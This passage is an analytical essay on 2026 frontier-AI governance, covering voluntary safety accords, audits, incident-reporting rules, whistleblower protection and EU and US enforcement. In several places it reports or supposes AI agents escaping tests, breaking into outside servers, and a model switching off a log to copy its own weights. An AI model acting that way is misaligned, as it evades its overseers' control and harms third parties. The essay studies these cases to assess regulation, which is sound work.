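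A company that has no standards on 1 February will have broken a commitment, while one whose committee hasn't met will only have missed an aim. The order of the dates is also awkward, since the auditor arrives up to a month before the standards are due and the board may review compliance on the day they are due. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

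Each of the six companies can write its own "minimum internal standards", so these do not set a common minimum for the industry, and a lax standard would meet the deadline as well as a strict one. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce a single shared standard, but they have no deadline.

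Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public and so might have treated a broken promise as deception.

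The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on the risks, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Companies therefore have to guess what counts as delayed.

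### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people, many of them by video, at the opening of the Paris Peace Forum. That evening his office published the resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). In an early report, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted six states and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands published a list with nine of each. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and no longer includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

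The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Some are far from the frontier of general-purpose AI; Synthesia, for instance, sells software that makes videos with artificial presenters. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion.

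The text is written on behalf of "policy makers, researchers and developers", although every listed signatory is a state or a company. Several research groups support it, including LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation, but their support does not commit them to following it. A government's signature presumably covers its own institutes, such as UK AISI. University laboratories are not covered, nor are developers that did not sign, even though the text says that "developers" commit.

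The verbs show how much each party has promised. The signatories "agree" to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations and to create a shared public repository for them, which outsiders will be able to check. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They only "acknowledge" the risk of attempts to strip a model's safeguards and the importance of addressing it, perhaps because several signatories publish or host open-weight models. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but this doesn't oblige them to pass any. All parties recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incident alerts. This is weaker than the Call for Control, whose signatories wanted to explore creating an institution, because here the parties have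 yet to decide whether they want one.

One clause gives governments some leverage over companies without new legislation. The signatories commit to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have "established or recognized", and recognising a standard is much quicker than passing a law. For example, if the British government formally recognised a standard for securing model weights, it could tell OpenAI and Anthropic that they had already promised to follow it. A court probably wouldn't enforce that promise, but refusing would embarrass the companies. The clause adds little where a law already exists, and it requires nothing where a country has neither set nor recognised a standard.

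### How a qualifier changes a duty

The clause on outside testing has the most qualifiers. Developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Without the quoted words, developers would have a clear duty to support evaluation of their models by qualified outsiders. The table applies the clause, with and without these qualifiers, to three invented developers.

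| What the developer does | Without the qualifiers | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses all outside testers, as it always has | Breach | Arguably no breach, since refusal is its existing practice |
| Lets outsiders test its largest model but not a smaller one | Breach for the smaller model | No breach if it judges the smaller model's risk to be low |
| Used to give testers full access, now gives them a customer account | Probably a breach | Hard to defend, since it departs from existing practice |

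The reference to existing practice is the most harmful part. Developers that were already open are asked to do the most, and those that never were are asked to do the least, which is the reverse of what a minimum standard is for. "Proportionate to the risk" is easier to defend, because low-risk software such as a spelling checker does not need a month of weapons tests. But the developer estimates the risk, and outside testing is supposed to check that estimate.

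The shutdown clause has a better qualifier. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use. Some such limit is unavoidable because a company can't switch off a copy that a stranger has downloaded. This limit can also be checked, since an inspector can establish which machines a company controls. But it excludes a model that has copied itself to someone else's servers, when a shutdown would be most urgent. A drafter could cover that case by also requiring developers to keep each model on machines they control until they decide to publish its weights.

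Drafters could similarly repair the testing clause by replacing "where appropriate" with a list of the models it covers, such as those trained with more than 10^25 operations, and deleting the words about existing practice. A developer could then avoid the duty only if its model fell outside the list, rather than by judging that testing was inappropriate.

### Three texts compared

| | Call for Control | White House Accord | Paris Declaration |
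|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission at first, later more than 27 leaders; no companies | The US president and six companies | Nine states and nine companies |
| Main absentees | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India, as of 22 September | Microsoft, Amazon and every developer outside the United States | United States, China, Google, Meta, xAI |
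| Duties | Testing before release, common standards, exploring an international body | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | Common evaluation, disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, work on incident alerts |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Checks | Independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risk | An auditor that the company hires and that reports to its board | Independent evaluators "where appropriate"; national authorities |
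| Penalties | None | None | None |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the Declaration. Together the two texts cover 13 companies, none of them Chinese. The Accord covers the more important developers and is the only one of the two that sets dates. The Declaration is broader and gives national authorities a part in checking.

### Empty promises or drafts of a law

CeSIA, the French non-profit that helps to run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, objects that the Paris text is too weak. The text sets no shared limits on risk, so two signatories could treat the same dangerous result differently and both keep their commitments. CeSIA campaigns for binding limits and would be unlikely to accept anything less, but the table supports its objection on this point.

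*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the danger. The government and the companies also both gain from announcing an agreement, whether or not they act on it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the Accord, gave $25 million with his wife in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

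Supporters reply that shared terms and dates prepare the ground for rules. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord "a start", and its text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, instead likes the Accord because he sees it as a path to a standard for self-regulation. He considers it in many ways a positive step, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Supporters of the Accord don't agree on whether a law should follow.

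A voluntary text can also change behaviour. In the invented example of developers A and B, losing customers and investors could take the place of a fine, and outside audits would make a broken promise more likely to be discovered. But this works only when people outside the company learn what the auditor found. On that reasoning, requiring a published summary of each audit would improve the Accord more than a longer list of controls.

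The Seoul summit offers some evidence that promises turn into law. Fourteen months after it, the EU's Code of Practice required its signatories to have a safety framework, and two months after that California required one by law. The summit can't fully explain these rules, since a California bill had proposed compulsory safety plans in February 2024, before the summit. California's law also mostly just requires developers to have a framework, and they still choose their own thresholds, as they did under the Seoul text.

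The Paris clause on testing is harder to defend as a first step. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral had already signed the EU Code, which requires independent evaluators with only two exceptions. For these companies' models in Europe, the clause is weaker than what they had accepted a year earlier. It could still be a first step in Canada or Japan.

Events in 2027 should help settle the argument. Hiring an auditor by 31 December will prove little about any of the six companies, especially Anthropic and OpenAI, which already worked with outside evaluators. It would mean more if a company published an auditor's criticism or delayed a model because of one. It would also matter if the six companies' internal standards turned out to be similar and public, because a regulator could then adopt the common part as a real minimum standard.

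The clearest evidence for the supporters would be a law or regulation that adopts a clause from the Accord, removes its qualifiers and adds a penalty. The critics would have the better case if the standards stayed private and opponents of regulation cited the Accord as a reason not to legislate. For now, US politics favour the critics' prediction. Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump still opposes, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has called agreement in Congress "elusive". There is less need for a voluntary text in Europe, where the Commission can already fine developers.

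## Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers

Outsiders can learn whether a developer meets a standard from an audit, from the company's own incident reports, or from an employee who speaks up. In the Hugging Face case, an auditor visiting OpenAI in the spring of 2026 could have found that its monitors weren't running on its hacking tests. A reporting duty could have led OpenAI to tell a regulator about the break-in once the company understood what had happened. But in late May, when one team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, only an employee could have warned outsiders.

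### An audit from scope to opinion

Suppose a developer promises to monitor every test in which a model can use tools, and to pause a test within 30 minutes of a severe alert. An audit of this promise starts by defining its scope, which is the months, teams and data centres the auditor will examine. The auditor and the company then agree on the criteria, such as what counts as a severe alert.

Next the auditor needs a complete list of tests, preferably compiled from records of which chips were in use. The safety team's own list would leave out tests the team never heard of, which are the most likely to run unmonitored. The auditor draws 300 tests at random and looks for a monitoring log for each. If all 300 have one, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% (three divided by 300) of all the tests ran unmonitored. The auditor might also trigger a false alert at night and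 time the response.

The company can correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor then gives an opinion. A financial auditor's opinion is unqualified if the accounts have no material problem, qualified if they are sound apart from a stated exception, and adverse if they are materially wrong. An AI auditor could use the same three categories. The board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary or a version with the secrets removed.

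Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit opinion can go out of date within days. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those change. By that standard, an opinion should lapse if the company starts testing in a data centre the auditor never examined.

This audit shows that the monitor was running, but not how well it works. Measuring that requires an evaluation, in which testers stage escape attempts and count how many the monitor catches. But good results for one model don't show that the company tests the others. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions.

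### How much an auditor can be sure of

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for frontier AI generally. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's own statements and considers risks across the whole organisation. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

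Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, so even a very good audit today can't rule out that a determined company fooled the auditor. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test, audit or insure AI and would gain from more auditing, but they still describe the limits of audits quite plainly.

To reach the higher levels, auditors need to see the model's internals, training records, the allocation of computing power and minutes of safety decisions, and to interview staff in private. Companies worry about leaks, but they already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where only part of the audit team would see it.

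Finding competent auditors may be harder than arranging their access. An auditor of frontier AI has to understand machine learning, computer security and corporate governance, and the few people who know all three are also in demand elsewhere. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, calls for a stronger system of outside assessment. Since working on the report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves are legitimate, but auditors who hope to work for a developer soon have a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for people moving between auditors and developers in either direction.

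### Who pays the auditor

Financial auditing shows the risk of letting a company choose and pay its own inspector. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen could have lost this annual income by issuing an honest adverse opinion. It approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001.

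Congress responded in 2002 by barring audit firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. For 2023, the board expected 46% of the audits it had inspected to contain at least one serious gap in the evidence behind the auditor's opinion. The board chooses some audits because they look risky, and a gap in the evidence doesn't mean the accounts are wrong. Even so, the figure is high for a profession with decades of experience and a dedicated inspector. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

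The American reform left companies paying their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that also changed who paid. Industrial plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid.

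A regulator could copy this for AI by charging developers a levy. New York will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, and a similar charge could pay for audits. Random assignment would be less effective than it was in Gujarat, because only about five to eight companies fall under SB 53. An audit firm would repeatedly meet the same few clients, and would know that it could lose other work if it offended one of them.

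### The first audit laws

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the yearly audits don't start until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The audits check whether a large developer complies with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, which must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days (Carahsoft, *Illinois SB 315*). By contrast, the final version of New York's RAISE Act omits the audits that earlier drafts required (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

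California regulates the auditors instead. Under two laws of September 2026, the state will set criteria for designating expert "independent verification organizations" and open a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the laws cover. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, fearing a separate Californian regime while national and international standards are still developing.

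The two laws define an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. That is an audit of procedures, so the register may not cover a firm that only tests models. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early draft of one bill would also have helped certified developers in court by presuming they had taken reasonable care. Such a presumption would give developers equally strong reasons to seek a certificate and to look for the most lenient certifier.

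The companies that signed the White House Accord must hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, before any of these rules apply. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, points out that the Accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). A firm could therefore help design a developer's controls and then judge them. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of auditors' work. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary from another audit firm, A-LIGN, also calls for rules and argues that they would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones.

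Both firms sell this kind of work, and strict qualifications would keep out some of their competitors. Their point about conflicts of interest is still sound, since Andersen had the conflict that Desai describes. Regulators should be more careful with the qualifications, because a rule that favours accredited accounting and security firms could exclude the small research groups that know most about how models misbehave.

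### What counts as an incident

An audit periodically samples a company's work, while an incident report covers one event soon after it happens. The rules differ on which events count. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident": theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" (California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025)).

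| Rule | What developers must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same four kinds | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one has occurred |
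| Illinois | Critical safety incidents | The state's emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | National authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
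| EU Code of Practice | As in the Act, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights | As above | As for high-risk systems, and 5 days for a cybersecurity breach |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California the clock starts when the developer discovers the incident, which gives companies a reason not to look very hard. New York's clock can start earlier, when the developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred (New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026)). Neither clock starts if nobody notices the incident, and Anthropic's three break-ins went unnoticed for months.

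### One near miss under each rule

In a hypothetical case, a large developer sells a model in all these places and also uses it internally to maintain software. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer finds that the model has switched off a log and begun copying its own weights to a rented server. The engineer cuts the connection after 4% of the file has been copied, and nobody is hurt.

California's clauses on weights and loss of control don't apply, because nobody died or was injured. The deception clause might apply, but the company would have to accept that switching off a log was deceptive and that the event showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In that case, its report is due by 16 March. New York's law has the same tests but a 72-hour deadline, which falls at 9 a.m. on 4 March. Illinois's law, which is modelled on the other two, also sets a 72-hour deadline.

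The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so the Act alone probably doesn't require a report. Under the Code, the company must report a model copying out its own weights within five days, by 6 March, but it could argue that 4% of a file isn't a copy. The company would therefore file four reports about this event if it were cautious, or none if it read every doubtful clause in its own favour.

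If the whole weights file had been stolen, the Code would clearly require a report. California's clause on weights would require one only once someone was hurt. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) argues that waiting for harm is a problem because a developer can detect the theft of its weights but can't see what the thief does with them. The paper recommends reporting before any harm when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. Of the triggers it examined in SB 53 and the EU Act, only the deception clause currently applies without confirmed harm.

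### Why a common definition matters

Regulators can't pool their incident reports if they count different things. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that the OECD and the EU Act count only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also counts events that nearly caused harm. There is also no agreed way to count repeated incidents with the same cause. If one faulty update leads a model to recommend wrong doses in 40 hospitals, one country could record a single incident and another could record 40, which might make the second country's hospitals look far more dangerous.

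Many countries have no incident reports to pool. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and recorded 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents and 78 cases where a rule was missing. Australia and Britain each have more than 40 relevant provisions on general-purpose AI, but only two on incidents.

Aviation shows why the definition should include near misses. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

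The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names and send out warnings about hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The reports help identify hazards but are a poor measure of how common they are, because nobody knows how many pilots don't report.

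AI has no widely adopted scheme of this kind, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. In Illinois, incident reports go straight to the Attorney General, the state's chief lawyer, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). That makes sense for a death but would discourage anyone from volunteering a near miss. In California, the reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state publishes only anonymous totals once a year. The law doesn't require anyone to warn other developers, so a second company could repeat the first one's mistake, as TWA did. There are also so few developers that removing names may not hide who they are. It would be better to keep compulsory reports of serious harm and add a separate, confidential channel for near misses, run by a technical body that can't fine anyone and can quickly alert every developer.

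### Whom whistleblower laws protect

Audits and incident reports depend on what a company records and is willing to show. An employee can reveal what the company left out, such as a test that managers cancelled or a warning they ignored.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, putting nearly $2 million in shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

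SB 53 partly fills that gap. It protects staff who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Developers may not use contracts to prevent such reports. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report.

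These rights belong only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer who maintains servers and happens to discover a runaway agent may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer, but mainly for reporting a violation of law, and an agent's unauthorised use of the internet may not be one.

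| | California, SB 53 | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former staff, job applicants, contractors, suppliers' staff and shareholders |
| For what | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
| Through which channel | The Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate; large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel | An internal channel or a public authority; the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent |

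The EU protects whistleblowers through a 2019 directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Office opened a secure channel for reports in November 2025. The directive covers far more people than SB 53, but they must have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of law. Ignoring a grave danger would usually qualify as a breach, because the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

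Illinois has added confidential reporting channels and protection against retaliation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York dropped the whistleblower clause from the RAISE Act, but its general labour law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. As of August 2026, proposals for a federal law were still before Congress.

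### Why people stay silent

Formal protection may not reassure someone whose career is at stake. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, concede that retaliation would be almost impossible to prove, but argue that the uncertainty itself frightens other staff.

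Employees may also withhold information from auditors. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests they may fear breaking a confidentiality agreement or exposing the company to legal action, or may own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed. Companies can respond by offering anonymous interviews, explaining exactly what a confidentiality agreement forbids and paying bonuses for compliance. But if only five people knew about a cancelled test, managers can probably guess who mentioned it, even if the interviews were anonymous.

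American federal law lets an employee disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't clearly cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, and it doesn't protect disclosures to journalists. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes whistleblower protection as only a partial answer to secrecy.

Companies worry that a frank incident report could become evidence in a victim's lawsuit. SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests but does not bar their use in court. Lawmakers could bar regulators from using a prompt and complete report to fine the company that filed it. Victims should keep their right to sue, since otherwise a developer could avoid paying for a disaster by reporting it on time.

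*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Beri and Baker favour anonymous reporting, protection for whistleblowers, advice for people still deciding whether to report, a well-staffed office and financial rewards. Thirty cases can't show how much each measure helps, especially since they exclude people who stayed silent.

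The usual model for whistleblower rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines their information leads to, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes. The same percentages would offer little incentive in California, where SB 53's largest penalty for one violation is $1 million. A whistleblower would receive at most $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. A reward scheme for AI would need much larger fines or a separate source of money.

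## Enforcement within one jurisdiction

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million may also be too small to make a rich developer comply. Governments have other ways to enforce a minimum standard. The table lists six tools, from mildest to strongest.

| Tool | What it does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Shows the public what a developer promised or did | Safety frameworks under SB 53 | Works only if customers or investors react |
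| Order | Tells a developer to correct a fault | A European request for better safeguards | Needs a penalty behind it |
| Fine | Takes money after a breach | Up to 3% of turnover in the EU | Worth paying if the breach earns more |
| Liability | Lets victims claim compensation | The class action over the Hugging Face break-in | Victims must prove who caused the harm, and usually fault |
| Withdrawal | Takes a model off the market | Two Anthropic models in June 2026 | Can't recall downloaded copies |
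| Licensing | Forbids release until an authority approves | China's rules for public chatbots | Delays harmless models too |

Regulators usually begin with the milder tools. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that persuasion works best when a company knows the regulator can escalate. Regulators in many countries would struggle to escalate against AI companies. Verification, compliance and accountability were among the weaker areas in most of the countries Qiao and colleagues assessed.

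### When a fine deters

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from the breach, as the example of developers A and B showed. The example below uses the EU's actual maximum fine, which is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*).

| Invented developer | Amount |
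|---|---|
| Yearly worldwide turnover | €20 billion |
| Maximum fine, at 3% | €600 million |
| Chance that a breach leads to a fine | 1 in 4 |
| Expected fine | €150 million |

Suppose the developer could avoid a month's delay by skipping some compulsory tests. If the delay would cost €100 million, the expected fine is higher, so skipping the tests would lose money on average. If the delay would cost €200 million, skipping them would save money on average unless the chance of detection rose above one in three. These calculations use the largest possible fine, but the Commission must keep fines proportionate to the breach. With a fine of €200 million, the expected cost is only €50 million.

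The example also shows why companies may not report their own breaches. A developer that discovers a breach and stays silent expects to lose €150 million. It has a financial reason to report the breach only if the fine after reporting would be smaller, or if concealment carries a large enough penalty of its own.

Start-ups have less to fear from fines. A company with turnover below €500 million can be fined at most €15 million, even if it has raised billions from investors. Delay also weakens the deterrent, because a company that expects to dominate the market in two years may not care much about a fine that arrives in five years.

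### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). The office can demand documents and test a company's model itself or through independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out the procedure and allows access to the weights and to anything the company's employees can reach. The Commission may also make the company turn off logs that would record the Commission's tests, so that the company can't learn the test questions.

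If an evaluation raises serious concern, the European Commission can request safeguards. Its *Article 93* also allows it to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company can offer its own remedies in talks beforehand, and the Commission can make them binding. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, ignoring a requested measure, giving false or incomplete information, or refusing access for a test. The fines for the last two make it riskier for a company to hide evidence of a more serious breach. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* that labs with a US address are still within the EU regulator's reach.

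The Commission can restrict models on the European market under Article 93. In an emergency, the July regulation also lets it keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that, at first sight, shows a breach. These provisions contradict the claim by Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer on Ireland's AI Advisory Council, that the AI Office cannot restrict models on the European market. He also told MLex (2026) that fines are the office's strongest power.

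Scannell's case is stronger if Article 93 is read alone, because the Commission can only "request" a withdrawal, and the penalty for refusing is a fine. A developer could also argue in court that a regulation on procedure cannot create a power to ban models if the Act doesn't spell out that power. Scannell's practical objection, that a ban achieves little if people can still reach the model online, is even stronger.

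An ordinary case will be slow. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years to impose a fine, and each new step in the investigation restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The chance of detection depends partly on the number of staff. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the enforcement unit had 36 people when its powers began, and Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 to monitor companies. The Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies, so the original unit had about one person for each. Staff numbers matter less when victims or the companies themselves disclose an incident, as happened in the summer.

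Those disclosures led to the first test of the new powers. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' break-ins, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission asked about external evaluation, the monitoring of use, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape.

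On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. The European Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening an investigation would not establish that either company had broken the law.

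### Whether the AI Act covers testing

Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and the European Union's AI Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but an accidental escape does not clearly count as such testing, because nobody planned a test on Hugging Face's servers.

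Scannell thinks the exemption clearly applies. He calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An anonymous Commission official replied that the AI Office won't enforce the Act during testing, but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The official's reading makes sense as policy, since an attack does the same harm whether or not the agent was being tested, but it is harder to find in the Act's text. Putting a product on the market normally means supplying it to someone, and a company hasn't supplied its agent to anyone when the agent breaks into a server.

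Another argument is that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, as the Commission told MLex. Apollo Research similarly reads the exemption as covering only the period before any deployment, internal or external, although it sees some uncertainty about general-purpose models. This argument would apply to a model that already maintains a company's software, but it is weaker for one that the company has only tested.

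The Commission could also largely avoid the exemption by investigating the models that both companies already sell in Europe. The companies must assess and reduce the risks of those models, and a failure to contain a similar model is evidence of how well they do so. The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it would not cover a test of a model already on sale.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, says deciding case by case does not give companies legal certainty. If the exemption covers escapes, he wants the Act changed. Lawmakers could make the Act cover escapes without regulating every experiment by exempting tests only while the model has no route to other people's systems.

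### California and New York

In California, only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53's penalties, by suing. Under the State of California's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), a large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement that the law forbids, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns in about 26 minutes. Even if every violation were detected, the penalty would deter such a company only from violations that earn it very little.

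The maximum penalty depends on what counts as one violation. If a developer has promised to monitor every test and leaves 300 unmonitored, a court could count one violation or 300, and the maximum could be $1 million or $300 million. Penalties for breaking a framework also make precise promises riskier than vague ones. A company that promises "appropriate" monitoring risks much less than one that promises to monitor every test.

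Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a short report on each new model, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

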